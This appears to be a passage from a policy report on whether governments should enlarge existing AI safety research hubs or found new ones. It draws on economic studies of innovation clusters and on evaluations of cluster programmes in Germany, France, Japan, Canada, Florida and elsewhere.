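One of Moretti's tests followed inventors who moved between cities to see whether their patenting changed, but his statistical model left out the change in cluster size that came with the move. When Wiebe (2026) added it, the effect disappeared. Wiebe published his results in the same journal, as a comment with the same title as the original.

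The other test was meant to rule out local causes, such as a subsidy that both attracted inventors and helped them patent more. Moretti predicted the growth of each cluster from changes in the number of inventors in other cities. But his code didn't sort the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city in successive years. After Wiebe fixed this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

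Neither correction proves that clusters have no effect. The data may misclassify some moves, for example, which would hide a real change in patenting. The correlation between cluster size and patents also remains, at 0.0588 in the sample Wiebe rebuilt so that others could reproduce it, but there is no good evidence that larger clusters cause more patenting. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, his own account of the work, Wiebe advises readers not to change their views much because of Moretti's paper.

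The quality of the patents is a further problem. In an appendix, Wiebe reports that doubling the size of a cluster goes with roughly 4 per cent more patents per inventor but 5 per cent fewer citations per patent. Wiebe suggests that companies in large clusters may file weak patents to use in lawsuits. AI safety organisations have little reason to do that, but an official who counted papers per researcher could still mistake quantity for progress. Wiebe also found that the elasticity was much higher in large clusters than in small ones, so a single average may not apply to both a hub of 50 and a hub of 500.

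In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) studied how the arrival of top inventors affects local inventors. They used American patents from 1977 to 2009 and defined top inventors as the 5 per cent with the most patents over the previous ten years. Top inventors may choose places that are already improving, so the economists used an outside cause of moves, differences in state income tax, to predict how many would move to each local labour market. They then checked whether patenting there rose with the predicted arrivals.

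One extra arrival raised local inventors' patenting by 6 per cent. The gain was 4 per cent among inventors who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor shared a patent with the newcomer. This is some of the best evidence that useful knowledge spreads between organisations in the same place, which matters for a city with several AI safety employers. However, the method assumes that taxes in other states affect local patenting only by changing who moves.

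The 6 per cent can't apply to every arrival, though. The area around Santa Clara in Silicon Valley gained 724 top inventors over the 33 years, or about 22 a year. If each had added 6 per cent, a typical year's arrivals would have multiplied local patenting by about 3.6, which is hard to believe. The average probably applies to places where such an arrival is rare. That is mildly encouraging for a new AI safety hub, where the arrival of a first senior researcher would be unusual, but the hub would also need other researchers nearby for the newcomer to help.

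### New neighbours and lost colleagues

Patent counts are a poor guide to how people benefit from working near each other. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied this on the Jussieu science campus in Paris, which spent 17 years removing asbestos from its buildings. Laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little influence over their new location, so chance largely determined which ones became neighbours. Catalini used 39,527 publications to compare pairs of laboratories before and after they began sharing a building.

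Sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Such collaborations were rare, so the chance rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a year. The increase took at least two years to appear. When new neighbours collaborated, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter, although they also seem to have produced more weak papers.

The gains came mainly from laboratories that worked on different topics and probably knew little about each other. Laboratories that already used similar keywords or cited similar literature showed no clear gain. Most AI safety researchers read the same forums and papers, so a hub that brings them together may start fewer new collaborations than one that places them near researchers in other subjects.

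Two laboratories at Jussieu were also only about 170 metres apart on average, yet scientists still missed useful partners across the campus. An AI safety organisation in east London may therefore gain little from one in west London unless their staff have a reason to meet. Fifty people in one building could have more useful contact than several hundred spread across a large city. If so, a government could get some of the benefit of a bigger hub by paying for a shared office in the hub it already has.

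New neighbours can also replace other partners. During the moves, laboratories collaborated more with others in the same building, but their collaboration with laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by more. Catalini treats this comparison as less reliable than the one between pairs. Still, it means hub organisers shouldn't count every new local collaboration as an addition to the field.

Pairs of researchers separated by the asbestos work did not publish together significantly less often, though the estimates are imprecise. They gradually cited fewer of the same papers, a sign that their research was diverging, while new neighbours' reading became more alike. This gives some support to the idea that several hubs would explore a wider range of approaches than one.

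A much larger and crueller separation began in Germany in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing university scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6 per cent of physicists, 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those dismissed. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) compares departments that lost scientists with those that did not, using records of scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

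Waldinger found no evidence that scientists left in the depleted departments published less than scientists elsewhere, even when the dismissed colleagues were outstanding. They should have published less if good colleagues nearby make scientists more productive. An earlier version of the study, from 2009, also tested the effect of losing the closest local colleagues, such as other theorists in a theoretical physicist's department, and again found no evidence of an effect. The dismissals might have hidden an effect by changing funding or career incentives, but Waldinger checked for several such changes and thought them unlikely to explain the result.

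The 2009 version estimates that losing an average co-author did make a scientist less productive, by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The whole effect came from pairs who had published together in the previous four years, many of whom worked at different universities. Professors seem to have depended much more on particular collaborators than on nearby colleagues.

Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students' later success, although it made no difference to professors. The students did not yet have a professional network outside their university. Most people in AI safety are recent arrivals, so many of them resemble those students more than the professors. For them, a city with good supervisors may be worth far more than the average elasticity implies, at least for the first few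 years.

These studies disagree about how much colleagues matter, perhaps partly because some looked at people arriving and others at people leaving. Murata and Nakajima found gains when someone arrived, and Catalini found them when laboratories became neighbours. The studies of departures found little loss, except among co-authors. Both results could be right if people learn a lot from a new colleague early on and keep what they learned when that colleague leaves.

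That explanation is incomplete, because many of the German posts stayed empty for years, and the professors who remained should eventually have missed the ideas their former colleagues would have contributed. Inventors in American companies may also depend more on local knowledge than professors who published openly and wrote to each other. Sharoni (2023) notes that economists know surprisingly little about how an inventor's move affects the colleagues who stay. If the German result applied to AI safety, a government could recruit 20 experienced researchers from London for a new hub without doing much harm to the other experienced researchers there, though the move would do more harm to anyone the recruits were supervising or writing papers with.

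### Working at a distance

Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, draws a similar conclusion from Catalini and other work. He argues that proximity matters a lot for starting and consolidating a working relationship, but much less once the relationship exists. If he is right, a researcher who has spent a year in London could move to Lisbon and keep most of her collaborators.

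The initial meeting can be short. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists from the same university to 90-minute sessions to share information. Those who met were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together. The result covers grant applications rather than finished research. People at one university can also easily meet again, so a single session might achieve less between cities. But a session costs far less than a building, and a government with researchers in several places could pay for regular visits and see whether joint projects follow.

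Kim, Morse and Zingales studied economics and finance departments and found that having good colleagues was associated with higher output in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s. They suggested that cheaper communication might have made local colleagues less valuable. However, they did not fully account for productive people choosing strong departments. Waldinger, who discusses the study, also points out that he found no local effect in the 1920s and 1930s, when scientists relied on letters, so better technology may not explain the later change.

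Working remotely is probably hardest for beginners, who have few working relationships to maintain. A remote fellowship is therefore more likely to succeed if it starts with several months near a supervisor.

### How many people would have to refuse to move

A government can use these elasticities to estimate when opening a new hub would produce more research than enlarging an established one. Suppose an established hub has 500 researchers and another city has 50 people who could work on AI safety. The government can invite the 50 to join the established hub or open a new hub for them where they live. Both options cost the same per researcher, and everyone is equally able. As in the earlier illustrations, a hub of N people produces N^(1+e) units of research, where e is the elasticity and one unit is what a researcher would produce alone.

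If everyone agreed to move, the established hub would always be the better choice for any e above zero. But if a share r of the 50 refused to move and did no safety research at all, the two options would produce the same when:

(500 + 50(1 − r))^(1+e) = 500^(1+e) + 50^(1+e)

| Elasticity | Output added if all 50 join the established hub | Output of the new hub | Refusals at which the options are equal |
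|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57.8 | 54.1 | about 6 per cent |
| 0.05 | 71.8 | 60.8 | about 15 per cent |
| 0.10 | 102.9 | 73.9 | about 28 per cent |

At an elasticity of 0.05, the new hub produces more if at least eight of the 50 would refuse to move. With the French estimate of 0.021, four refusals are enough. If the true elasticity were zero, which Wiebe's corrected tests don't rule out, one refusal would be enough. For a smaller group, the refusal rate must be higher for the new hub to produce more, because members give up more by staying apart. For ten people at an elasticity of 0.05, it must be about 22 per cent.

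These thresholds are low, and more than 28 per cent of a group could plausibly refuse to move to another country. But the example favours new hubs because it assumes that everyone who refuses is lost to the field. Some would work remotely, and if each of them produced one unit, the output of a person with no colleagues, the threshold would rise to about half of the group for all three elasticities. It would be higher still if they produced more by keeping in close touch with the established hub. The argument for a new hub is therefore stronger for people who would otherwise work outside the field than for those who already have a remote job in it.

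A new hub also needs administrative staff. If five of its 50 posts went to payroll, security and visas, the threshold at an elasticity of 0.05 would rise from 15 to about 24 per cent. Any delay in opening would raise it further.

The supply of supervisors could matter more than the elasticity or start-up costs. The formula gives the same result for a hub of 50 beginners as for one of 50 people with a normal mix of experience. If a lack of supervision made everyone in the new hub 20 per cent less productive, the threshold would rise from 15 per cent to about 32 per cent. The formula also leaves out what the established hub would lose if some of its supervisors moved to the new one.

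The formula also leaves out factors that favour the new hub. Its researchers may have useful colleagues in the city's universities and companies, so a group of 50 may be less isolated than it seems. They may also study problems that the established hub neglects, and the formula doesn't account for the value of variety.

A ministry can at least investigate the refusal rate before it commits any money. It could advertise the same posts in both cities, at salaries that buy a similar standard of living, and ask applicants which they would accept and what they would do if they got neither. People don't always do what they say they will, and an advert won't reach those who have never considered the field. But 50 honest answers would help the ministry make its own choice more than a slightly more precise estimate of the elasticity would.

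## What happened when governments backed existing clusters

Most of the measured benefits of clustering come from clusters that grew without a plan. Uyarra and Ramlogan (2012) point out in *The Effects of Cluster Policy on Innovation* that studies of these clusters don't show whether government funding would have the same effect. Several countries have funded places that were already strong in an industry or a science, and economists have compared some of the results with places or firms that got no funding.

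### Germany's BioRegio contest

In the early 1990s Germany had good biologists and large drug companies but few biotechnology firms. The federal research ministry launched the BioRegio contest in 1995, and 17 regions entered. An independent jury chose Munich, the Rhineland and the Rhine-Neckar area around Heidelberg, largely because each already had a critical mass of firms and research institutes. It also gave a special vote to Jena, a small city in the former East Germany.

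Dohse and Staehler (2008), in *BioRegio, BioProfile and the Rise of the German Biotech Industry*, report that €76.7 million was reserved for the winners. They found that employment in specialist biotechnology firms grew by 11.8 per cent a year in the winning regions between 1998 and 2006, compared with 2.4 per cent a year in regions that won neither this contest nor its successor. Over the eight years, that compounds to about 144 per cent and 21 per cent respectively.

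The number of firms also rose faster in the winning regions, partly because more than 60 per cent of the money went to companies, most of them start-ups. In a survey of German biotechnology firms and institutes, 84 per cent of respondents agreed at least partly that the funding had created too many firms, some of which could not survive. But 90 per cent agreed at least partly that the contests had started collaborations that would not otherwise have happened.

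Private investors also put more into the funded firms, an average of €35 million each, against €21.5 million for firms that neither contest had funded. The grants may have made firms more attractive to investors, or the programme may have picked firms that investors already liked. Dohse and Staehler say they can't tell which from their data. They also warn that nobody knows how the winning regions would have done without the contest, which coincided with a stock market boom.

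The successor contest, BioProfile, gave €50 million to three more regions, but each had to concentrate on one specialism within biotechnology. Employment there grew by only 3.3 per cent a year. Dohse and Staehler think this was partly because the regions struggled to gather enough firms in such narrow specialisms. BioProfile also started just as the stock market crashed, so the narrow themes don't explain all of the slow growth. AI safety is also a narrow specialism within its field, and a contest that funded only AI safety could run into the same shortage.

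### How the comparison group changes the result

Germany's BioRegio contest illustrates selection bias well, because one table of patent counts supports four different conclusions. *Does the Support of Innovative Clusters Sustainably Foster R&D Activity?* (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2011) counted biotechnology patent applications in Germany's 426 districts before and after the contest. The average district in a winning region went from 83.6 applications in 1991–1997 to 236.6 in 1998–2006, so one accurate conclusion is that patenting there nearly trebled.

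Some of the rise comes from comparing seven years with nine. Applications per year rose by about 120 per cent, which is still impressive until one looks at everyone else. The simplest correction divides the winners' growth by the growth of a comparison group:

relative effect = (W₁ / W₀) / (C₁ / C₀) − 1

Here W₀ and W₁ are the winners' patents before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison group's.

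| Comparison group | Its own growth | Winners' growth relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| None (winners before and after) | – | +183 per cent |
| Entrants that won neither contest | +93 per cent | +46 per cent |
| Districts that never entered | +168 per cent | +5 per cent |
| Regions that later won BioProfile | +281 per cent | −26 per cent |

Biotechnology was growing almost everywhere in Germany, so most of the winners' growth would probably have happened anyway. The last row is unfair to BioRegio in one respect, because the BioProfile regions were receiving their own grants by the end of the period.

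Engel and colleagues then adjusted for differences between districts, such as their industries and the share of employees with technical training. After the adjustment, the winners gained 72 per cent over entrants that never won and 59 per cent over districts that never entered. The 59 per cent figure was only 5 per cent in the raw data, so nearly all of it comes from the statistical model, and different adjustments might give a much smaller number.

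The 72 per cent estimate has another weakness. It excludes the later BioProfile winners from the losing entrants, leaving a comparison group that had failed to win twice, which makes the BioRegio winners look better. When Engel and colleagues put the BioProfile winners back and ended the comparison in 2002, the gain over all losing entrants fell to 15 per cent. Compared with the future BioProfile winners alone, the BioRegio winners did 28 per cent worse. The 15 per cent estimate is probably the most believable because it includes all the losing entrants.

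These comparisons also show that the jury picked the biggest biotechnology regions and passed over smaller ones that were growing faster. An AI safety funder who looks mainly at headcount and past papers could make the same choice without noticing.

### After the money stopped

BioRegio's funding was temporary, so researchers can check whether the winners kept their lead after it ended. Patents take too long to appear to be a good measure of this, so Engel and colleagues counted federally funded research projects instead. That count is hard to interpret for the funded years, because winning regions had preferential access to the ministry's ordinary grants and could have gained projects without becoming better at research.

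The measure is more useful for 2003–2007, after the preference ended. The winners still had 24 per cent more projects than the losing entrants, relative to each group's starting level. Compared with districts that never entered, the gain was 9 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only joint projects between several organisations remained clearly higher, by 25 per cent. The winners' share of federal biotechnology money was 32.1 per cent before the contest, 33.8 per cent during it and 27.3 per cent afterwards.

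That fall doesn't prove the programme failed, because the total budget was growing and the winners received about as much money as before. Other regions were also catching up. Ten more had organised themselves as biotechnology regions by 2005, and many state governments were supporting their own. Comparing the winners with regions that had adopted a similar approach makes the programme look less effective than it was. The published version of the study, *Does Cluster Policy Trigger R&D Activity?* (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2013), reports a short-term gain for the winners and mixed results afterwards.

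Neither version found that losing regions benefited from applying, although supporters of contests often say they do because applying forces local organisations to agree on a plan. Engel and Heneric (2005), in *Stimuliert der BioRegio-Wettbewerb die Bildung von Biotechnologieclustern*, concluded that giving funding only to the winners did not build up their biotechnology industries significantly more than those in losing regions. Dohse and Staehler's employment figures seem to contradict this, but their comparison group included places that had never entered and had less to build on.

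The figures for basic science may be the most relevant to a research funder. Dohse and Staehler report each region's share of grants in biotechnology and medicine from the German Research Foundation, which judges proposals on scientific merit. The four winners' combined share barely changed, from 26.6 per cent in 1991–1995 to 26.4 per cent in 2002–2004. Jena, which the jury had chosen for its promise, had the largest relative gain. Its share doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, growing fastest just after the contest. The Rhineland gained more percentage points, rising from 9.3 to 10.4 per cent. Jena was also recovering from decades of East German rule, so the contest may explain only part of its gain.

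### Bavaria's high-tech programme

Bavaria's government spent far more. In 1994 it began a development programme of around €4 billion without a clear plan for the money. In 1999 it started a more focused successor, with about €1.45 billion for five technologies, including life science and information technology. This paid for technology centres, support for start-ups and links between clusters across the state. An equivalent in AI safety would connect London, Oxford and Cambridge instead of enlarging one of them.

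*The Extension of Clusters* (Falck, Heblich and Kipar, 2008) used a yearly survey of more than 1,000 German manufacturers on whether they had introduced a new product or process. The published version, *Industrial innovation* (Falck, Heblich and Kipar, 2010), compares changes over time between Bavaria and other states, and between targeted and untargeted industries.

As an invented example, suppose the share of innovating firms in the targeted industries rises by ten percentage points in Bavaria and four elsewhere, a difference of six points. In untargeted industries, it rises by three points in Bavaria and two elsewhere. That one-point difference suggests Bavaria was doing slightly better anyway, so subtracting it gives an estimated programme effect of five points.

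The actual estimate was 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points. In the 2008 version, the gain came mainly from large firms. The survey also records whether an innovation required research spending or led to a patent, a rough guide to its importance, but it overrepresents large firms. Even so, this is one of the better results for cluster policy, because a boom that helped all of Bavaria, or all German technology firms, would not produce it.

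The published study also found that firms in the targeted industries cut their own research spending by 19.4 per cent on average, but gained better access to outside knowledge and cooperated more with public institutes. The firms may have got more from each euro by using shared laboratories, or the state may have paid for research they would have funded themselves. AI companies could also cut their own research spending if a public institute took over some of their safety testing, so a ministry should ask how they plan to use the savings.

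### France's small grants to struggling industries

In 1998 the French regional planning agency invited groups of firms in the same industry and area to propose joint projects, such as a common brand or help with exporting. About 100 groups applied, and around half received money in 1999. The agency funded another 50 in 2000. It called the groups local productive systems, and officials hoped to imitate Italy's industrial districts.

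*Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2010) compared 483 member firms with similar firms outside the programme from 1996 to 2004. The members had been falling behind in productivity before they joined, and they continued to fall behind afterwards. The study found no robust effect on employment or exports and no significant effect on survival.

The firms were mostly in declining industries and weaker regions, although the programme was meant to move from sharing money fairly between regions to spending it where it would achieve most. Martin and colleagues suggest that politicians may prefer to help declining industries, or that struggling firms lobby harder because they have more to gain. France did better at choosing strong firms in a later, much larger programme, the competitiveness clusters, which had €1.5 billion for 2006–2008.

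The disappointing result is weak evidence about what clusters can do, because the grants were so small. The average grant was about €37,500, and it went to a joint body instead of the firms. The groups that supplied usable membership lists had 57 firms each on average, so an equal division would have given each firm about €660. No realistic cluster policy could reverse a manufacturer's decline with that little money. The study is better evidence about how officials choose what to fund.

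The same economists had found in earlier work that French clusters were already close to the size that maximised productivity in the short run. If so, firms were already considering many of the benefits of being near each other when they chose where to locate, which left little for a subsidy to improve.

### Japan's Industrial Cluster Project

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry started its Industrial Cluster Project in 2001 to connect small firms with universities and with each other. Nishimura and Okamuro (2011), in *R&D productivity and the organization of cluster policy*, studied 229 small firms, some of which had joined. Membership alone did not make a firm's research more productive. Firms that worked with a partner in the same cluster region had fewer and lower-quality patents. The exception was collaboration with a national university in the region, which was associated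 with more patents and no loss of quality.

A companion paper by Nishimura and Okamuro, *Subsidy and networking*, compared direct research subsidies with indirect help, such as advice and introductions to partners. The indirect help was more strongly associated with results. That is encouraging for a ministry with a small budget, but firms chose which services to use, and the keenest firms probably used the most.

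Firms may end up with poor partners if they choose them because they are nearby or because the programme rewards local cooperation. An AI safety programme that required London organisations to work together could also produce poor partnerships, since the best collaborator for a particular project might be in Toronto.

The Japanese government has also paid rival companies to do research together in consortia, without requiring them to be near each other. Martin and colleagues cite Branstetter and Sakakibara, who found that membership of these consortia raised patenting, though the effect was quite small after full adjustment.

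### Programmes for excellent science

Industrial programmes mostly aim at sales, jobs and patents, whereas an AI safety institute produces research and tests. Germany's Excellence Initiative, which ran from 2006 to 2017, is closer in purpose to such an institute. The federal and state governments spent about €4.6 billion on graduate schools, on research groups called clusters of excellence, and on the development plans of a few universities. International reviewers judged the proposals. A cluster typically received about €6.5 million a year and was usually based at a single university and its neighbouring institutes.

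Unlike most regional programmes, the competition took money away from some earlier winners. Karlsruhe, Göttingen and Freiburg won funding for their university plans in the first phase but lost it in 2012, when other universities replaced them.

A commission led by the Swiss physicist Dieter Imboden reviewed the initiative in 2016 and thought it had made German universities more dynamic. Its effect on research was harder to measure, because the government was also increasing other science budgets. Comparing winners with losers also introduces selection bias, because reviewers had chosen universities that already published well.

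France began its Laboratories of Excellence programme in 2010, and an international jury chose 171 projects in two rounds. Most brought existing research groups together around one theme, with funding planned for around a decade. A government could similarly pay AI safety groups in several universities to work as one laboratory. This would be cheaper than a new building, but the French laboratories could recruit from large, established disciplines, whereas an AI safety laboratory might have to train many of its members first.

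With 171 winning projects and many unsuccessful applicants, evaluators can compare the winners with plenty of applicants who narrowly missed funding. A ministry could do the same on a smaller scale in AI safety by funding eight university groups from 30 applications and keeping the reviewers' scores.

### American wartime research contracts

The most favourable long-run evidence comes from US military research funding during the Second World War, which wasn't a cluster policy. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicine and other military needs. It wanted results quickly, so it mostly chose organisations that could start at once.

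Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, compared combinations of place and technology that received more wartime research funding with those that received less. Patenting grew rapidly after the war where this research had been concentrated, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. High-technology employment and the number of new companies also increased. The programme shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies it had funded, so the gains did not just move from one city to another.

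The sums and the circumstances were extraordinary. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology employed several thousand people at its height, many of them physicists whose universities could spare them because of the war. A ministry could not gather AI safety researchers on that scale, because it would need several times as many as the field has. The laboratory closed at the end of the war, but much Cold War defence money later went to the same places, so it is difficult to credit the wartime contracts with everything that followed.

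The Office's method is easier to copy than its scale. It identified urgent problems and paid capable organisations to work on them where they already were. A government would not need to choose a city for a hub before contracting for work on, for example, how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

### Canada's AI institutes

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy is the closest precedent in subject matter. Its first C$125 million, announced in 2017, went largely to three institutes in cities that already had leading researchers: Yoshua Bengio in Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Richard Sutton in Edmonton. The research organisation CIFAR ran the programme and used much of the money for research chairs, which pay academics to work in Canada. The 2021 federal budget promised up to C$443.8 million more over ten years, though a large part was for computing, standards and the commercial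 use of AI.

CIFAR and the institutes say the strategy attracted and kept researchers, trained students and drew in companies. CIFAR lists more than 100 chairs, some of whom moved from other countries. It also commissioned an impact assessment from the consultancy Accenture in 2020, and in 2023 worked with Deloitte on a report that described Canada's pool of AI talent as growing faster than those of other rich countries. All of this evidence comes from the funded organisations or from reports they helped to commission. The chairs are easy to verify, but the growth in talent, like the growth after BioRegio, is hard to attribute to the funding because AI was booming everywhere.

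Canadian law requires departments to review continuing grant programmes every five years. Reviewers typically assess whether a programme is still needed and whether it met its stated aims, relying heavily on interviews, documents and data from the recipients. This evidence can show that an institute hired the people it was paid to hire, but not how many would have come or stayed anyway.

A better test would compare the three cities with Vancouver and Waterloo, which had strong computer science departments in 2017 but no national AI institute. This comparison would still be imperfect, because some researchers in those two cities later held chairs through the three institutes and so received some of the same support.

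Edmonton may be the most informative of the three because, as a small city, it had the most to lose if researchers left. DeepMind opened its first laboratory outside Britain there in 2017 and closed it in 2023. The university and the public institute remained, so local researchers had somewhere to go. This is a reasonable argument for core funding in a place that depends on one or two companies, though it rests on a single episode.

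The strategy was for AI in general, and safety was a small part of it before 2025. Montréal's machine learning community later supplied staff to LawZero, which Canada and Germany now fund. But a government that copied this indirect route would have to wait for researchers to move into safety, and they might not want to.

### Why the reviews are inconclusive

Uyarra and Ramlogan examined evaluations of 16 cluster programmes in developed countries. They found that programmes often gave organisations resources and contacts that helped them innovate. High-technology clusters were better than traditional industries at attracting private money. But they found no clear evidence that the programmes produced strong and lasting gains in innovation, productivity or employment.

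This does not show that the programmes failed. Most countries run few of them, each with a handful of winners. Dohse and Staehler decided against a regression because Germany had too few biotechnology regions to separate the effects of the contests from other influences. Cluster policy also includes both a €37,500 marketing project and a state's €1.45 billion technology policy, so an average of the two would mean little.

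Timing also makes these programmes hard to evaluate. A new collaboration may take several years to produce a paper or a patent, and by then other programmes have started and losing regions have found money elsewhere. Governments often want a verdict sooner. Much of the detailed data comes from evaluations that ministries commissioned, so little is known about programmes without a commissioned evaluation, which may well include the least successful.

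The studies also measure what is easiest to count, whereas Cantner, Graf and Hinzmann (2013) looked at who worked with whom in a later German cluster contest. Small and medium-sized firms used the contest to connect with prominent local organisations but made fewer links among themselves, so the network became more centralised. A hub like that can look well connected but lose most of its links if one organisation closes. Funding that ties every small group in London to the UK AI Security Institute could create the same dependence, which wouldn't show up in a headcount.

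### Features of the better programmes

There are too few comparable programmes to isolate the effect of any one design choice, but open competition is one feature that recurs among the better results. BioRegio and the Excellence Initiative had independent juries and serious rivals, whereas France's local productive systems set undemanding conditions at first and ended up with weak firms. Competition seems to help governments avoid bad choices, but it doesn't stop them from choosing places that would have succeeded anyway, and BioRegio's jury still missed the fastest growers. A ministry could reserve part of an AI safety competition for small groups that have grown quickly, and judge them on recent work instead of size.

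The evidence for ties to universities is somewhat stronger. In Japan, local collaboration had a poor record except when it involved universities, and Engel and Heneric found that scientists at public research institutes were central to turning discoveries into companies in their own region. AI safety needs companies less, but universities also supply students and colleagues from other subjects. A public institute could share staff with a university, as long as it could still hire without waiting for a faculty's permission.

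Uyarra and Ramlogan also conclude that private organisations should be involved early and that each cluster needs dedicated managers who can reconcile public and private interests. In AI safety, these organisations include the companies whose models the researchers test. These companies should have a say in practical matters such as access and security, but it would be unwise to let them choose which risks a public institute studies.

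An end date lets a government move money to better candidates, as Germany did in 2012 under the Excellence Initiative, although it later replaced the initiative with a permanent programme. An end date doesn't make a hub self-sustaining, since BioRegio's winners kept only part of their advantage after the special funding stopped. For an AI safety centre, a fixed term of perhaps seven years, with a decision on renewal in the fifth, would give researchers time to finish substantial work and to look for other jobs if funding wasn't renewed. A two-year term would mostly attract people who could easily leave.

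## What happened when governments founded new hubs

A government that funds an existing cluster may pay for growth that would have happened anyway. If it founds a new hub instead, few people may come, or they may leave when the money ends. Florida's programme for founding hubs is among the best documented, because state law requires a review of it every three years.

### Florida's imported institutes

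In October 2003 Florida's legislature set aside $310 million for a branch of the Scripps Research Institute, a biomedical institute in San Diego, to make the state less dependent on its existing industries. The money covered equipment and salaries for the first ten years. It came from federal stimulus funds, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows regional technology policy. Palm Beach County added a package worth $200 million.

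In 2006 Florida created a fund to attract more institutes. By the end of 2012 the fund had made eight awards, and public and private partners in the chosen areas had promised at least another $526 million. The job figures below come from *Florida’s Biotechnology Industry Is Expanding; Cluster Growth Continues to Slowly Progress* (2013), a review by OPPAGA, the legislature's research office.

| Organisation | State money promised | Jobs required | Jobs by the end of 2012 |
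|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | $155.3 million | 303 | 223 |
| Max Planck Florida | $94.1 million | 135 | 88 |
| Hussman | $80.0 million | 296 | 146 |
| Vaccine and Gene Therapy Institute | $60.0 million | 200 | 97 |
| Torrey Pines | $24.7 million | 189 | 109 |
| SRI | $20.0 million | 200 | 86 |
| Draper | $15.0 million | 165 | 57 |
| IRX | $0.6 million | 283 | 0 |
| All eight | $449.7 million | 1,771 | 806 |

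The table shows slow progress more than failure, because the final deadlines ran to 2018 and a recession had begun in 2007. Max Planck signed its contract in March 2008, had two employees in 2009 and moved into its permanent building in 2012.

The later record is worse. Burnham, another San Diego institute, never reached 303 jobs in Orlando. The state tried to recover half its award, but Burnham said it did not intend to repay any of it, according to Florida Politics' *Another day, another ding for Florida’s economic incentive programs*. The Vaccine and Gene Therapy Institute shut down. Florida Trend's *Florida's life sciences industry is on the map* reports that five of the fund's eight life science recipients struggled to meet their projections.

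Universities took over much of what remained. The University of Florida absorbed the Scripps branch in 2022, Florida International University took on Torrey Pines's laboratory, and the University of Central Florida moved into Burnham's building. Scientists still use these laboratories, but they now work for institutions that were in Florida before the programme began.

It is less clear whether the institutes attracted anyone else. OPPAGA found no substantial cluster growth in its 2010 review. Between 2008 and 2011, biotechnology research jobs grew by 44.3 per cent in Florida, while those jobs fell by 1.3 per cent nationally. But research was a small part of the industry, and total biotechnology employment fell by 10 per cent in Florida, against 3 per cent nationally. Some of the growth in research jobs probably came from the institutes' own hiring, which the state had paid for. Judging whether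 a hub was forming would require excluding those jobs.

Florida also spread the eight recipients over six counties. A researcher who left Burnham in Orlando could not easily take a job at Max Planck, more than two hours' drive away. But Scripps and Max Planck shared a Florida Atlantic University campus in Jupiter, and both laboratories are still open.

Florida judged its biotech institutes mainly by jobs, a measure that suited neither the state nor the institutes. San Diego Reader's *Florida biotech subsidies not working* describes a report in which a state office pointed out that research creates fewer further jobs in the local economy than many other industries do. A government that wants AI safety research would care less about those further jobs and could write the contract around what it wants, such as a working team that can test a new model within a month of getting access.

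### Terman's plan for New Jersey

Florida brought research institutes to places with little industry, whereas New Jersey in the 1960s had the laboratories of 725 companies and about 50,000 scientists and engineers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Be Copied*. But New Jersey had no leading engineering university that wanted to work with those companies. Princeton was nearby, but its faculty mostly avoided applied research.

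In 1965 a group of New Jersey businessmen hired Frederick Terman, who had made Stanford the academic centre of Silicon Valley as its dean of engineering and then provost. He proposed a small graduate university, funded by companies and staffed by Nobel laureates and other distinguished researchers on loan from those companies' laboratories. A Bell Labs engineer who heard Terman present the plan recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Special places* that he left the room excited. The companies' agreement then broke down and the funding disappeared.

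*Selling Silicon Valley* (Leslie and Kargon, 1996) traced the failure to the companies. The electronics firm RCA would not join a partnership with Bell Labs, the oil company Esso did not want to share its best researchers, and drug firms such as Merck preferred to keep their research money in house. A similar effort in Dallas also failed. The historian Heppler (2017) lists three misjudgements that Leslie and Kargon attribute to Terman. Terman overrated what a university could do and underrated how hard it is to get competitors to cooperate. He also overlooked how much Stanford had gained from defence spending, and did not see that large corporations with laboratories in many places have different needs from start-ups.

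The clients were businessmen, so the case is little evidence of what a government could have done with its own money. Adams adds in *Why Is There No Silicon Valley in New Jersey?* that Terman never asked his clients that question. Adams thinks Terman cared less about regional growth than about using the promise of it to build the university he wanted. A ministry that asks an eminent AI researcher to design a new institute should expect similar priorities, and should get a second opinion from someone who won't run the institute.

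A government that copied the loan arrangement could open an institute quickly, because AI companies employ many of the field's most experienced researchers. But the companies are rivals, and each would have reason to keep its best researchers and lend others. The institute would also be testing AI systems made by its own staff's employers.

Terman did better in South Korea, where the government was the client. In 1971 it founded a graduate institute in Seoul to train scientists and engineers for Korean industry, following a plan he had helped write. In Johns Hopkins University's *Recreating Silicon Valley Is Easier Said Than Done* (1997), Leslie and Kargon explain that the Korean state pushed fierce competitors such as Samsung and Hyundai to work together. The institute, now known as KAIST, already had an established faculty and a reputation when it later moved about 100 miles south to Taedok,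 a new town of government laboratories. Few democracies today could push companies so hard, though a government could pay for an AI safety institute itself and require companies by law to give the institute access to their models.

### Ecuador's City of Knowledge

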